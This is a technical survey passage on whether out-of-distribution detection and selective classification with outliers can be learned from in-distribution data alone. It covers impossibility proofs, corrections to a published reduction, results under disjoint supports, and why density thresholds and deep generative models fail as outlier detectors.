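| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The required value is 0 throughout because one rule makes no errors on ID inputs and another makes none on outliers. An algorithm that isn't given π must use the same probability of accepting a for every π. Accepting a with probability 0.58 gives an expected excess loss of about 0.146 at both π = 0.1 and π = 0.5, and no other probability gives a smaller worst-case loss over these two values.

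In this example, the algorithm may know p_I and p_O completely and lack only π. This obstacle differs from the one in the k-point proof, where the algorithm may know π but not where the outliers are. Fang and colleagues show that when there is only one possible p_I and one possible p_O, the linear condition is both necessary and sufficient for learnability.

Their Theorem 4 applies the condition to the set of all distributions. If H contains two rules that divide inputs differently into ID and outliers, one rule accepts some input x that the other labels an outlier. A distribution can place all ID inputs and all outliers at x, with the first rule's label as the correct ID label. The first rule then makes no errors on ID inputs and the second makes none on outliers, so the linear condition would require a total loss of 0. But under 0–1 loss, any rule that accepts x has a total loss of at least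 π, and any rule that refuses it has a total loss of 1 − π. At π = 1/2, every rule has a total loss of at least 1/2, so H is not learnable.

### The published reduction

Franc and colleagues extend this result to the SCOD problem by a reduction. They argue that an algorithm able to learn the SCOD problem could also learn a problem with fixed costs, which is impossible by Theorem 4. In the fixed-cost problem, described earlier, L_FN is the cost of refusing an ID input and L_FP is the additional cost of answering an outlier. The best selector for this problem compares r(x) + [π L_FP/(1 − π)] g(x) with L_FN, while the best SCOD selector compares r(x) + [α t/(1 − α)] g(x) with its threshold λ. The two rules agree if π = α, L_FP = t and L_FN = λ, so an optimal SCOD solution also solves the fixed-cost problem with these values. The remaining step is to show that a nearly optimal SCOD solution is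 also nearly optimal for the fixed-cost problem.

The first step of this argument has a gap. It cites Fang and colleagues for a proof that the fixed-cost problem is unlearnable "for any triple of constants" π, L_FN and L_FP. Theorem 4 does not cover a fixed, known π, because its proof relies on the algorithm not being given π. If π is known to be 0.1 in the one-point example, accepting x is best, and an algorithm can do so without any data.

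Garov and Chaudhuri examine this distinction in an appendix. If some rule makes no errors on either ID inputs or outliers, it does not matter whether the share is known. A total loss of at most ε × min(π, 1 − π) at one share then implies that R_in and R_out are both at most ε, so the total loss is at most ε at every other share. Overlap rules out such a rule. Garov and Chaudhuri note that Fang and colleagues' proof does not apply when the share is known, and that detection is then learnable for some sets of distributions with overlap.

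The k worlds nevertheless prove the claim about fixed constants if the comparison is with the best of all rules. Take π = 0.1, L_FN = L_FP = 1 and k = 100. In world i, refusing only x_i has a cost of 0.9/100 = 0.009. A selector with acceptance rate tpr has an average cost over the 100 worlds of at least 0.9(1 − tpr) + 0.1 tpr, which is never below 0.1. Every algorithm therefore has an expected excess cost of at least 0.091 in some world, even if it is given π. For any other positive costs and any π strictly between 0 and 1, a large enough k also gives a positive lower bound on the excess cost.

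Another difficulty is that L_FN is not a constant, because the reduction sets it equal to λ, which depends on p_I and p_O. In the three-region example, λ is 0.45 in world 1, where the best selector accepts part of B. In world 2, where the best selector accepts A and C and refuses B, λ can be anything from 1.45 to 1.97. An algorithm that learned the SCOD problem would thus solve a fixed-cost problem with one value of L_FN in world 1 and a different value in world 2. This contradicts a theorem about a single value of L_FN only if the theorem still holds when restricted to the distributions for which λ has that value.

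The ten worlds of the direct proof satisfy this further requirement. With t = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the score is 0 at the nine values without outliers and 9 at the value with outliers, so λ = 1 works in every world. The corresponding fixed-cost problem has π = 0.5, L_FP = 0.9 and L_FN = 1. Refusing only x_i gives a loss of 0.05, while every selector has an average loss of at least 0.45 over the ten worlds. The reduction can therefore be completed, but only with worlds that already prove the theorem directly.

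The final inequalities also contain errors of sign, which can be corrected. For a SCOD solution (h, c) within the tolerances, Franc and colleagues aim to show that its excess cost in the fixed-cost problem is at most

ε1 tpr(c) + α ε2 fpr(c).

The last line of their proof derives this from a term containing tpr(c) − t, which they bound by ε2. Definition 2 doesn't justify that bound, because it limits only how far tpr(c) can fall below t. The algebra actually gives t − tpr(c), which Definition 2 does bound by ε2.

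An earlier step multiplies an inequality by tpr(c) − t. If the selector falls short of t, this factor is negative and the inequality reverses. Handling that case separately adds at most (1 − α) λ ε2 to the bound. The addition would be a problem if λ could be arbitrarily large, but it cannot. The best selector refuses a fraction 1 − t of ID inputs, all with scores of at least λ, so λ(1 − t) is at most the average score over ID inputs. Since g averages at most 1 over ID inputs,

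λ ≤ [ℓ_max + α t/(1 − α)]/(1 − t),

where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss. With 0–1 loss, t = 0.9 and α = 0.5, λ is at most 19, and the additional term is at most 9.5 ε2. It still shrinks to 0 with ε2, so this part of the proof survives with a larger constant.

### The best of all rules, or the best in the class

The direct proof avoids all these difficulties. It doesn't use Theorem 4, and it covers every t and α strictly between 0 and 1, randomised selectors and algorithms, and any π, known or unknown. It also proves a stronger result than Theorem 3, because under Definition 2 it doesn't require H to contain two different selectors.

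A class whose only selector accepts everything is not learnable under Definition 2. In each of the ten worlds, that selector's fpr is 1, so its risk is at least α above the optimum of 0, however many examples the algorithm receives. Yet in a footnote to the theorem, Franc and colleagues say that classes with a single selector reduce to ordinary prediction, which is learnable when the class is not too complex. That description fits a definition like Fang and colleagues', which compares the algorithm's output with the best rule in H.

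Under such a definition, however, Theorem 3 would be false for some classes. Suppose H contains one classifier and two selectors, one that accepts everything and one that refuses everything. Only the selector that accepts everything has a tpr of at least t, so an algorithm that always returns it is optimal within H for every p_I and p_O.

A fixed score with an adjustable threshold behaves similarly when the classifier makes no errors. Suppose the selector accepts inputs with scores below the threshold. The lowest threshold that keeps tpr at t or above then accepts the fewest outliers, whatever p_O is, and ID data are enough to find it approximately. But the resulting selector is nearly the best only among selectors that use the same score, and that score may be poor.

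The direct proof extends to comparisons within H if H is rich enough. It is enough to have k inputs such that, for each one, H contains a selective classifier that refuses that input, accepts the other k − 1 and labels them correctly. The optimum within H is then 0 in each world, as before, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

Many classes satisfy this condition. Suppose any classifier in H can be combined with any selector in H, and the selectors always output 0 or 1. If the selectors have a VC dimension of at least k, they shatter some set of k inputs, so for each of these inputs, some selector refuses it and accepts the other k − 1. Any one classifier in H can supply the correct labels. For t = 0.9, a VC dimension of 10 is therefore enough to make the SCOD problem unlearnable from ID data, even relative to the best rule in H. In ordinary binary classification, any class with that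 VC dimension is PAC learnable.

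## Outliers that never fall where in-distribution data do

The direct proof of the impossibility theorem places every outlier on a value that ID inputs also take. Real outliers may not overlap with ID inputs in this way, since a scan of a new disease is seldom identical to a scan of a familiar one. It is therefore natural to forbid overlap, which weakens the premise that every outlier distribution is possible.

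The *support* of a distribution is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. If the supports of the outlier distribution and p_I are disjoint, meaning they share no points, the likelihood ratio g(x) is 0 everywhere on the support of p_I, and the score s(x) reduces to the conditional risk r(x) there. The best selector rejects everything outside the support of p_I, which makes its fpr 0, and applies an ordinary threshold on r(x) inside it.

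When the in-distribution and outlier supports are disjoint, the best selector depends only on p_I, so a developer who knew p_I exactly could work it out. The remaining difficulty is that a finite sample may not show where the support of p_I ends. With overlap, knowing p_I is not enough, because the ten worlds of the direct proof share one p_I but have ten different best selectors.

### What a finite sample leaves out

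Suppose each input takes one of a million values. In world i, every outlier equals x_i, and ID inputs are spread evenly over the other 999,999 values. The developer has 10,000 ID examples and knows the correct label of every value. At least 990,000 values are missing from the sample. One of them is the outlier value and the rest are ID values that were not drawn, but the developer cannot tell from the sample which one is the outlier value.

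The values in the sample account for at most about 1% of ID inputs, so a selector with a tpr of at least 0.9 must accept about 90% of the values missing from the sample. Averaged over the worlds that could have produced the sample, it accepts the outlier value with probability about 0.9. In at least one of these worlds, its expected fpr is therefore at least that high, although the best selector in that world has an fpr of 0.

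More examples would solve this particular problem, because a selector that accepts exactly the values in the sample never accepts an outlier, and its tpr reaches 0.9 with about 2.3 million examples. But for any sample size fixed in advance, some worlds have a hundred times as many values, so the SCOD problem remains unlearnable even when overlap is forbidden. As in the direct proof, the excess cost in the worst world is close to αt.

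### Rich classes and finite input spaces

Fang and colleagues had already proved a negative result for outlier detection with disjoint supports, which concerns the class H of available rules. Their Theorem 5 assumes that

- for every input, some rule in H refuses it;
- rules in H can accept arbitrarily many inputs;
- H has finite VC dimension when one looks only at which inputs each rule accepts.

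Under these assumptions, detection is not learnable over all pairs with disjoint supports.

Learning fails because H is too small. Suppose a rule in H accepts m inputs, where m can be arbitrarily large, and the ID inputs are spread evenly over a chosen subset of them, with the labels this rule gives. The outliers may all be copies of any one of the remaining inputs, and the ID sample does not depend on which one. To succeed in every case, an algorithm must return a rule that accepts all the chosen inputs and refuses the rest of the m. The chosen inputs could be any non-empty subset, so H would need a rule for each one. H would then shatter arbitrarily large sets, which contradicts its finite VC dimension.

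If the number of possible inputs is finite, H can contain every rule. Theorem 8 covers this case when there is a single ID class. It again assumes that every input is refused by some rule in H, and that H includes the rule that accepts everything. Detection is then learnable under disjoint supports if and only if H contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that refuses everything.

With all those rules available, a learner can succeed by memorising the sample and refusing every input not in it. An input with probability p is missing from n examples with probability at most e^(−pn), so it adds at most p e^(−pn) to the expected share of ID inputs refused. That product never exceeds 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. With N possible inputs, the expected share refused is therefore at most N/(en), whatever p_I is. For 1,000 possible inputs, about 37,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%.

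Theorem 14 applies this to fully connected neural networks and to detectors that threshold a score computed from their outputs. Under disjoint supports, some network architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, larger architectures also work. The theorem assumes that the loss for mislabeling an ID input is no greater than the loss for refusing to label it. This holds if both losses are 1, but not in the usual setting for abstention, where refusing has a smaller loss than making a mistake.

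Every digital input space is finite, so the condition always holds in practice, but the bound N/(en) is uninformative until n is similar in size to N. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, N is 2^784, or about 10^236.

Theorem 11 instead limits the number of possible ID distributions. It assumes that the input space is bounded and that p_I, including its labels, is one of a finite list. Detection is then learnable if and only if a *compatibility* condition holds:

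for each p_I on the list and each tolerance ε, H contains a single rule whose ID loss is within ε of the lowest in H and whose outlier loss is within ε of the lowest in H for every p_O permitted with that p_I.

When compatibility holds, the expected excess loss can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n. The ten worlds of the direct proof violate compatibility because they share a single p_I and no single rule works for all ten outlier distributions. Compatibility holds if the permitted outliers avoid the support of p_I and H contains a rule that accepts exactly that support with the correct labels. A finite list of possible ID distributions thus removes the difficulty of the million values, where there can be arbitrarily many such distributions, and leaves only the difficulty caused by overlap.

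Fang and colleagues justify the finite list by noting that researchers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This justification is weak because a dataset is only a sample from a distribution, and the theorem requires a list of the candidate distributions themselves before training. A hospital's future scans might not follow any distribution on that list.

### Letting the algorithm decide how many examples it needs

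Garov and Chaudhuri ask how much of the difficulty comes from fixing the sample size in advance. They study outlier detection without class labels, with a known outlier share π and a loss of 1 for each mistake. *Uniform* learning fixes the sample size in advance, as the PAC definition does. In their version of *non-uniform* learning, the algorithm may draw any number of ID examples, but it must stop with probability 1 and return a rule that meets the usual tolerances ε and δ.

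Non-uniform learning is possible with the million values, and with any larger number. The algorithm accepts only the values it has seen, measures what share of fresh ID examples it accepts, and draws more examples until that share is high enough. This works because values repeat. If inputs vary continuously, a new ID input almost never equals an earlier one, and accepting any input outside the sample risks accepting an outlier.

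Garov and Chaudhuri prove that disjoint supports are then not enough even for non-uniform learning. Their argument starts with ID inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If an algorithm eventually stops drawing examples with probability 1 on such data, then for some number M it will almost certainly stop within M examples. They then remove a gap so short that M examples from the full interval would almost certainly miss it, and put all outliers at the gap's midpoint. The supports are now disjoint, but the algorithm almost certainly receives a sample that could equally have come from the full interval, so it stops just as early and returns the same rule.

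Let a be the expected fraction of the interval that this rule accepts. Averaged over all positions of the gap, the rule accepts the outliers with probability about a and refuses ID inputs with probability about 1 − a. Its expected loss therefore averages about

π a + (1 − π)(1 − a),

which is never below the smaller of π and 1 − π. The lowest possible loss in each of these worlds is 0.

The published lower bound on the worst expected loss, π(1 − π), is smaller than the one derived above because its proof counts the loss on outliers in worlds with a gap and the loss on ID inputs in the world without one. Counting both losses in the same worlds raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.5 when half the inputs are outliers. This bound cannot be improved, because a rule that always accepts has a loss of π and one that always refuses has a loss of 1 − π. In the worst case, no algorithm does better than choosing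 between these two rules without looking at the data.

Yet for any fixed pair with disjoint supports, a simple detector converges to the right answer. It accepts any input that lies within a distance ρ of some example, and ρ shrinks slowly as the sample size n grows, for instance as n^(−1/(2d)) for inputs with d coordinates. Every outlier lies at some positive distance from the support of p_I, so fpr tends to 0 as ρ shrinks. The balls of radius ρ around the examples still cover more and more of the ID inputs, so tpr tends to 1. But the algorithm cannot reliably tell when to stop drawing examples, because, as the gap worlds show, there may be a gap too short for the examples drawn so far to reveal.

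### Why VC dimension does not settle the matter

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* conjectured that compatibility is enough for learnability whenever H is learnable in the ordinary sense. The gap worlds are a counterexample when each rule in H accepts the whole interval except one point. No rule refuses two points, so H has VC dimension 1 and is learnable in the ordinary sense. In every gap world, the rule that refuses the gap's midpoint makes errors with probability 0. The position of the gap determines the midpoint, so each p_I comes with only one p_O and compatibility holds, but detection is still not learnable.

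Garov and Chaudhuri's published counterexample lets the outliers sit at any point in the gap. Compatibility then fails, because a single rule would have to abstain on all these points. Their version of the conjecture requires only a good rule for each pair of distributions separately, so the counterexample refutes that version. If the outliers are fixed at the midpoint of the gap, the example also refutes the original conjecture.

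So a small VC dimension gives no guarantee here, though a large one does rule out uniform learning when the dimension is defined for the set of permitted distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri say that this set shatters a collection of points if, however the points are divided into two groups, some permitted pair has one group in the support of p_I and the other in the support of p_O. Their no-free-lunch theorem states that uniform learning is impossible if the permitted pairs shatter arbitrarily large collections and probability can move freely within each support.

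Suppose an algorithm draws n examples, and take 3n shattered points. Spread ID inputs evenly over 2n of them, chosen at random, and outliers evenly over the other n. The sample contains at most n of the ID points, so at least half of the ID inputs fall on points the algorithm has not seen. If it accepts all the unseen points, its loss is π. If it refuses them all, its loss is at least (1 − π)/2. The algorithm cannot tell unseen ID points from outliers, so accepting some unseen points and refusing the rest does no better on average than the smaller of these two numbers.

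Extra structure can make a dimension of 1 sufficient. Suppose ID inputs always occupy an interval from 0 to some unknown end point of at least 1, and outliers always lie outside it. The algorithm can accept everything from 0 up to the larger of 1 and its largest example. It never accepts an outlier, and 93 examples are enough to accept 95% of ID inputs with probability 99%. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a general result of this kind, which requires one permitted ID support that no permitted outlier distribution overlaps (here, the interval from 0 to 1) and a way to check which combinations of points the permitted distributions allow.

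### Accept only what cannot be an outlier

The algorithm in the last example follows Garov and Chaudhuri's *maximal zero OOD risk procedure*. Given a sample, the procedure accepts an input only if that input lies outside the support of p_O in every permitted pair of distributions whose ID support contains all the examples. The true pair is one of these, so the fpr is always 0, and performance depends only on how many ID inputs the procedure accepts.

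This lets the algorithm decide when to stop. It cannot measure fpr without outliers, but the procedure already guarantees an fpr of 0. It can measure tpr on fresh ID examples. If tpr tends to 1 for every permitted pair, the algorithm can keep enlarging the sample until the measured tpr is high enough, making the check stricter in later rounds so that the chances of a false pass add up to at most δ.

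If we assume only that the in-distribution and outlier supports are disjoint, the procedure accepts nothing but the examples themselves, since any other point might be an outlier. Its true positive rate is then 0 for continuous inputs. Further assumptions enlarge the region it can safely accept.

**Balls around the examples.** Suppose the supports of p_I and p_O are more than a known distance τ apart. Fang and colleagues use this condition to define *far* outliers. No outlier can then lie within τ of an ID example, so the detector can accept every input that does. If the ID support also has a diameter of at most R, one can cover it with B small cubes, each of diameter τ, where B is less than (2√d R/τ)^d. A single example in a cube makes the whole cube acceptable. Cubes that each hold less than ε/B of the ID inputs hold less than ε altogether, so the algorithm can afford to miss them. Each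 of the others escapes n examples with probability at most e^(−εn/B). The probability that any of them does so is at most B e^(−εn/B), which falls to δ at

n = (B/ε) ln(B/δ).

For two coordinates, R = 1 and τ = 0.1, B is at most 800. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 181,000 examples are enough. For ten coordinates, the upper bound on B is about 10^18. The cube argument gives a loose bound, but in the worst case the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. A ten-dimensional ball of diameter 1 can hold nearly 10 million points that are more than 0.1 apart, and the permitted pairs shatter them. By the no-free-lunch argument, 3 million examples would therefore not be enough. With a hundred coordinates, the number of such points is at least about 10^70. Far fewer examples would be needed if the ID data lay near a surface of much lower dimension.

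Without a limit on the diameter, no single sample size is enough for all distributions, because arbitrarily many points can lie more than τ apart. Non-uniform learning is still possible, because for any given p_I some bounded region contains almost all the ID inputs.

**Smooth densities.** Garov and Chaudhuri also allow outliers with no known minimum distance from the ID data, provided that one of the two distributions has a density that changes gradually. The density at two points a distance u apart may differ by at most C u^γ, where C and γ are known positive constants (*Hölder continuity*). If this holds for p_O, the outlier density is 0 on the ID support and at most C u^γ at distance u from it, so small enough cells around the examples contain few outliers. If it holds for p_I instead, the ID density must be low near any outlier, so the detector accepts only cells that contain many examples.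 Both conditions exclude the gap worlds. Outliers confined to a very short gap would need a steep density, and an ID density that falls gradually to 0 at the gap would leave a visible dip around it.

A region is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the sample, the smallest convex region that includes every example, so the detector can safely accept any input in the hull. On a line, the hull runs from the smallest example to the largest, and 212 examples are enough for it to cover 95% of ID inputs with probability 99%, whatever p_I is.

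In two dimensions, the hull can exclude almost all new ID inputs. Suppose 95% of ID inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the other 5% lie inside it. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so the detector accepts at most 5% of new ID inputs, however many examples the developer collects. No other algorithm avoids the problem for all such distributions, because one can cut a thin slice from the edge of the disc and place outliers there. The rest of the disc is still convex, and a sample may not reveal the cut.

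The difficulty disappears for non-uniform learning if p_I has a density, because the boundary of a convex region has zero area and ID inputs therefore fall on it with probability zero. With enough samples, the hull then covers nearly all ID inputs. Uniform learning still fails. For example, almost all ID inputs could lie in small discs around some corners of a regular polygon with many corners, with outliers around the rest. No corner lies in the hull of the others, so every division of the corners into ID and outlier groups is possible and the no-free-lunch argument applies.

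The table summarises the results for detection from ID data when supports are disjoint.

| Further assumption | What the detector accepts | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the distributions? | Learnable with one sample size for all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the examples themselves | No | No |
| Supports more than a known τ apart | Balls of radius τ around examples | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
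| p_O has a Hölder density with known constants | Small cells that contain an example | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| p_I has a Hölder density with known constants | Small cells that contain many examples | Yes | If the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Convex ID support | Convex hull of the examples | On a line only | On a line only |
| Convex ID support, and p_I has a density | Convex hull of the examples | Yes | On a line only |

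These results carry over to classifiers that must also label the inputs they accept. Garov and Chaudhuri show that, under disjoint supports, one can learn a detector and an ordinary classifier separately and then combine them. For the SCOD problem, one would also reject inputs that the detector accepts but that have a high conditional risk, provided that selective classification on the ID data is learnable.

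When outliers overlap with ID data, combining a detector and a classifier that are each optimal on their own can be worse than refusing every input. In one of their examples, two equally likely classes and the outliers all have the same distribution over inputs, and 40% of inputs are outliers. The best detector accepts everything, because ID inputs are more common. The classifier then mislabels half of the ID inputs, which adds 0.3 to the loss, and the accepted outliers add 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Refusing everything gives a loss of 0.6.

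### Where the known distance would come from

The positive result for far outliers depends on knowing τ. In every gap world, the supports are separated by half the width of the gap, so assuming only that the distance is positive rules out none of these worlds and leaves detection as hard as before. Guessing too large a τ makes the detector accept outliers, while guessing too small a τ makes it refuse more ID inputs or require more examples.

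ID data cannot supply τ, because the same p_I is compatible with outliers at any distance. Developers often tune detectors on a separate collection of outliers. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) object that this collection is chosen ad hoc and may not represent the outliers met in use. Their method tunes a detector using only the network's training data. It consistently outperformed their baselines for detectors with many parameters and performed comparably for detectors with few. Such a method may choose parameters that suit many kinds of outliers, but it cannot establish a minimum distance for unseen ones.

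Convexity needs no such constant, but it is implausible for raw images. The midpoint between two patients' chest scans is an image of one overlaid on the other, and the hospital would never take a scan like that.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that separation may occur when ID inputs and outliers differ clearly in content or style, or in the internal representation of a suitably trained network. Many detectors measure distances in such a representation. Fang and colleagues note that one of them, which uses the distance to the nearest training examples, is consistent for far outliers if the inputs belong to a closed and bounded set and the ID classes are learnable. But a representation can also remove separation. If a network maps an outlier and an ID input to the same internal values, the two overlap for any detector that uses only those values, even though the original inputs differ.

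Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is feasible for *near* outliers, which resemble ID inputs in content or style, and note that some of these tasks may involve overlap. The results for smooth densities answer part of this question, for near outliers that do not overlap with ID inputs.

Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic, since nobody picks benchmark outliers to defeat a particular detector, and they propose studying average performance instead. The average would have to favour some distributions over others, because the gap argument and the no-free-lunch argument already average over equally likely worlds, and the algorithm fails on that average too.

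## Treating rare inputs as outliers

The detectors in the previous section accept an input only if it cannot be an outlier. A more common approach is to refuse rare inputs. The developer estimates the density of the ID inputs and refuses any input where that density is below a threshold. This uses ID data alone, so by the impossibility theorem it can work only under some assumption about the outliers. The developer makes that assumption implicitly by choosing the units in which to measure density.

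### When a density threshold is optimal

In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) start from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated" and look for the region where the density of the data exceeds a given level. Density here is probability per unit of size, and a *reference measure* μ gives every region of inputs its size, such as length on a line or volume in space.

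Let μ have a total size of 1, and let f(x) be the density of p_I relative to μ. If the outliers are distributed according to μ, their own density relative to μ is 1 everywhere, so

g(x) = 1/f(x).

Refusing inputs with a high g then means refusing inputs with a low f. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other selector with the same tpr accepts fewer outliers. The SCOD score becomes r(x) + [α t/(1 − α)]/f(x), which the developer can estimate entirely from ID data.

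For outlier detection alone, a threshold on f is also optimal under any other p_O for which g falls as f rises. In the SCOD problem with α below 1, the developer must also know how large g is to weigh it against r. If some common inputs have a higher g than some rarer ones, a density threshold that falls between them wrongly refuses the rarer inputs and accepts the common ones.

*Learning Minimum Volume Sets* (Scott and Nowak, 2006) treats the same problem as a search for the region with the smallest μ-measure that contains at least a fraction t of the ID inputs. If the outliers follow μ, a region's μ-measure is the fpr of the selector that accepts exactly that region, so the search is the SCOD problem with α = 1, restricted to selectors that always output 0 or 1.

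Knowing μ makes this problem learnable, because μ gives the fpr exactly and the sample is needed only to estimate the tpr. Suppose the algorithm chooses from a class of regions with finite VC dimension, and the ID sample is large enough that, with high probability, each region's share of the sample is within η of its true share. The algorithm picks the region with the smallest μ-measure among those that hold at least a fraction t − η of the sample. These include every region that holds at least a fraction t of the ID inputs, so the chosen region has μ-measure no larger than the smallest of them, and it holds at least a fraction t − 2η of the ID inputs. Scott and Nowak derive their finite-sample bounds from the same kind of uniform convergence.

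Another method is to make artificial outliers. Steinwart and colleagues treat finding a density level as binary classification, with the data as one class and μ as the other. In *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*, Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) generate the second class artificially and train a standard classifier to separate the two. This becomes difficult when inputs have many coordinates. Suppose μ is uniform on a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and all ID inputs lie in a smaller cube inside it with sides of 0.9. Only about one artificial point in 38,000 falls inside the smaller cube, so the artificial class provides very little information about the shape of the ID data there.

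Even when the problem is learnable, the best possible selector can still perform poorly. For example, if the ID inputs follow μ, no selector detects outliers better than accepting inputs at random.

### Bounded densities and Theorem 12

Few developers could say exactly how outliers are distributed. Theorem 12 of Fang and colleagues asks for less. It assumes that

- μ is finite, and for every permitted pair, an equal mixture of p_I and p_O has a density between 1/b and b throughout the support of μ, for some fixed b;
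- for every permitted pair, some rule in H makes no errors on either ID inputs or outliers (realizability);
- H has finite Natarajan dimension.

The *Natarajan dimension* extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. The class H shatters a set of points if each point can be assigned two different labels so that, for every way of choosing one of the two at each point, some rule in H makes exactly those choices. The dimension is the size of the largest set that H shatters. For example, if H can label one scan "pneumonia" or "outlier" and, independently, another scan "healthy" or "outlier", its dimension is at least 2. With only two labels, the Natarajan dimension equals the VC dimension.

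Under these assumptions, a classifier can learn from ID data alone both to detect outliers and to label ID inputs, and its expected excess loss can shrink almost as fast as 1/√n.

To see why, let μ again have a total size of 1, and suppose the learner chooses, among the rules that label every training example correctly, the one that accepts the smallest region, measured by μ. Because some rule makes no errors, ID inputs and outliers occupy separate regions, apart from a set of probability zero. Each distribution therefore has a density between 2/b and 2b in its own region.

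With enough examples, the chosen rule refuses or mislabels at most a fraction ε of ID inputs. The part of the ID region that it refuses then has a μ-measure of at most εb/2. The rule accepts no more in total than the error-free rule does, so the part it accepts outside the ID region also has a μ-measure of at most εb/2. The outlier density there is at most 2b, which gives

fpr ≤ 2b × εb/2 = b² ε.

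With b = 4, for instance, a rule that refuses or mislabels at most 0.3% of ID inputs accepts at most 4.8% of outliers. The ID sample limits the error rate on ID inputs, and the density bounds turn that limit into one on the share of outliers accepted. The measure therefore makes it possible to limit this share without outlier data.

The upper density bound means that outliers must cover at least 1/(2b) of μ, so they cannot all sit in a very short gap. The Hölder condition of Garov and Chaudhuri also rules this out. In the earlier example, all outliers shared one of a million possible values. If μ gives every value the same weight, b must be at least 500,000, and the bound b² ε is too large to be useful for any realistic sample.

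The lower bound is also hard to satisfy, because every region to which μ gives weight must contain a reasonable share of either the ID inputs or the outliers. A uniform measure over all possible images fails this condition when both sources produce recognisable pictures, since nearly all possible images look like random noise. A suitable μ would have to concentrate on images that one of the two sources might produce, so choosing it requires some knowledge of the outliers.

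Realizability matters as much as the density bounds. If μ is spread evenly over the ten values, the ten worlds of the direct proof satisfy those bounds with b = 5.5. They violate only realizability, because the outlier value is also an ID value. For a single ID class and rules based on fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that one permitted pair with overlap makes detection unlearnable when π is free. They conjecture that with several ID classes, detection is learnable in some special cases with overlap.

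Minimum-volume sets still work when the in-distribution and outlier distributions overlap. The developer specifies the outlier distribution and fixes t, so the best region does not depend on π, whereas the best rule for Fang and colleagues' total loss can.

### The same inputs in other coordinates

Suppose an input is a number x between 0 and 1 and the ID density is 2x, so small values look rare. With t = 0.9, a density threshold refuses x below 0.316, because a fraction 0.316² ≈ 0.1 of ID inputs falls there.

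We could instead record y = x², which is natural if x is the brightness of a pixel, because image files commonly store roughly the square root of light intensity. The probability that y ≤ u is the probability that x ≤ √u, which is u. The ID density of y is therefore 1 everywhere, and no value looks rare. If we record z = x⁴, the density is 1/(2√z), which is lowest at the top of the scale. A density threshold then rejects x above 0.949 and accepts the small values that looked rare at first.

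The table gives the fpr of three selectors, all with a tpr of 0.9, when outliers are spread evenly in each coordinate.

| Selector | Outliers even in x | Outliers even in y = x² | Outliers even in z = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse x below 0.316 (low density in x) | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Refuse x above 0.949 (low density in z) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Accept at random | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each density threshold does better than random acceptance when the outliers are uniformly distributed in the coordinate where its density is measured, but worse than random when they are uniformly distributed in the other coordinate.

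The likelihood ratio g does not have this ambiguity, because a change of coordinate multiplies both densities by the same factor. If the outliers are uniform in x, then g = 1/(2x). In terms of y, the ID density is 1 and the outlier density is 1/(2√y), so g = 1/(2√y) = 1/(2x), as before. Changing coordinates therefore leaves the detection problem the same but changes the assumption about outliers built into a density threshold.

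Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, turn this into a general objection. They propose that, given unlimited data and model capacity, whether a detector flags an input should not depend on which of several equivalent representations the developer uses. Density thresholds violate this principle even when the developer knows the density exactly. In one dimension, changing coordinates divides the density at each point by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old one. For example, if x has density 2x between 0 and 1, then y = x² has density 2x/(2x) = 1.

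One can choose the new coordinate to produce almost any ranking. Let p be the ID density, positive everywhere, and let s be any continuous positive score that stays above some positive minimum. The coordinate

z(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(u)/s(u) du

changes at the rate p(x)/s(x), so the density at x becomes exactly s(x). With several coordinates, it is enough to change one of them. Le Lan and Dinh also show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of representation can exchange the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution as it was. Fixing the distribution in advance, for example by training a network whose internal values follow a bell curve, therefore doesn't settle which inputs count as rare.

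Their example with coloured pixels needs no unusual transformation. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, and about one in a thousand is white. In colour space, the black shades fill a cube with a thousand times the volume of the white pixels' cube, so the two groups have the same density. A viewer would consider the white pixels anomalies, but a density threshold flags a rare dark grey instead.

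### Why density models fail on images

Neural networks that estimate densities often fail as outlier detectors. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures of animals and vehicles, that give higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. Models trained on pictures of clothing do the same with handwritten digits. A density threshold performs worse than chance on such pairs. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that normalizing flows, one family of these models, learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, along with other features that are not specific to the training images.

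One explanation is that house numbers do have a high density under the distribution of CIFAR-10 images, but in a region so small that samples almost never fall there. Consider 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but its probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and nearly every sequence that occurs has around 75 heads. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes accepting an input only if it belongs to the model's *typical set*, which in the coin example consists of sequences with about 75 heads.

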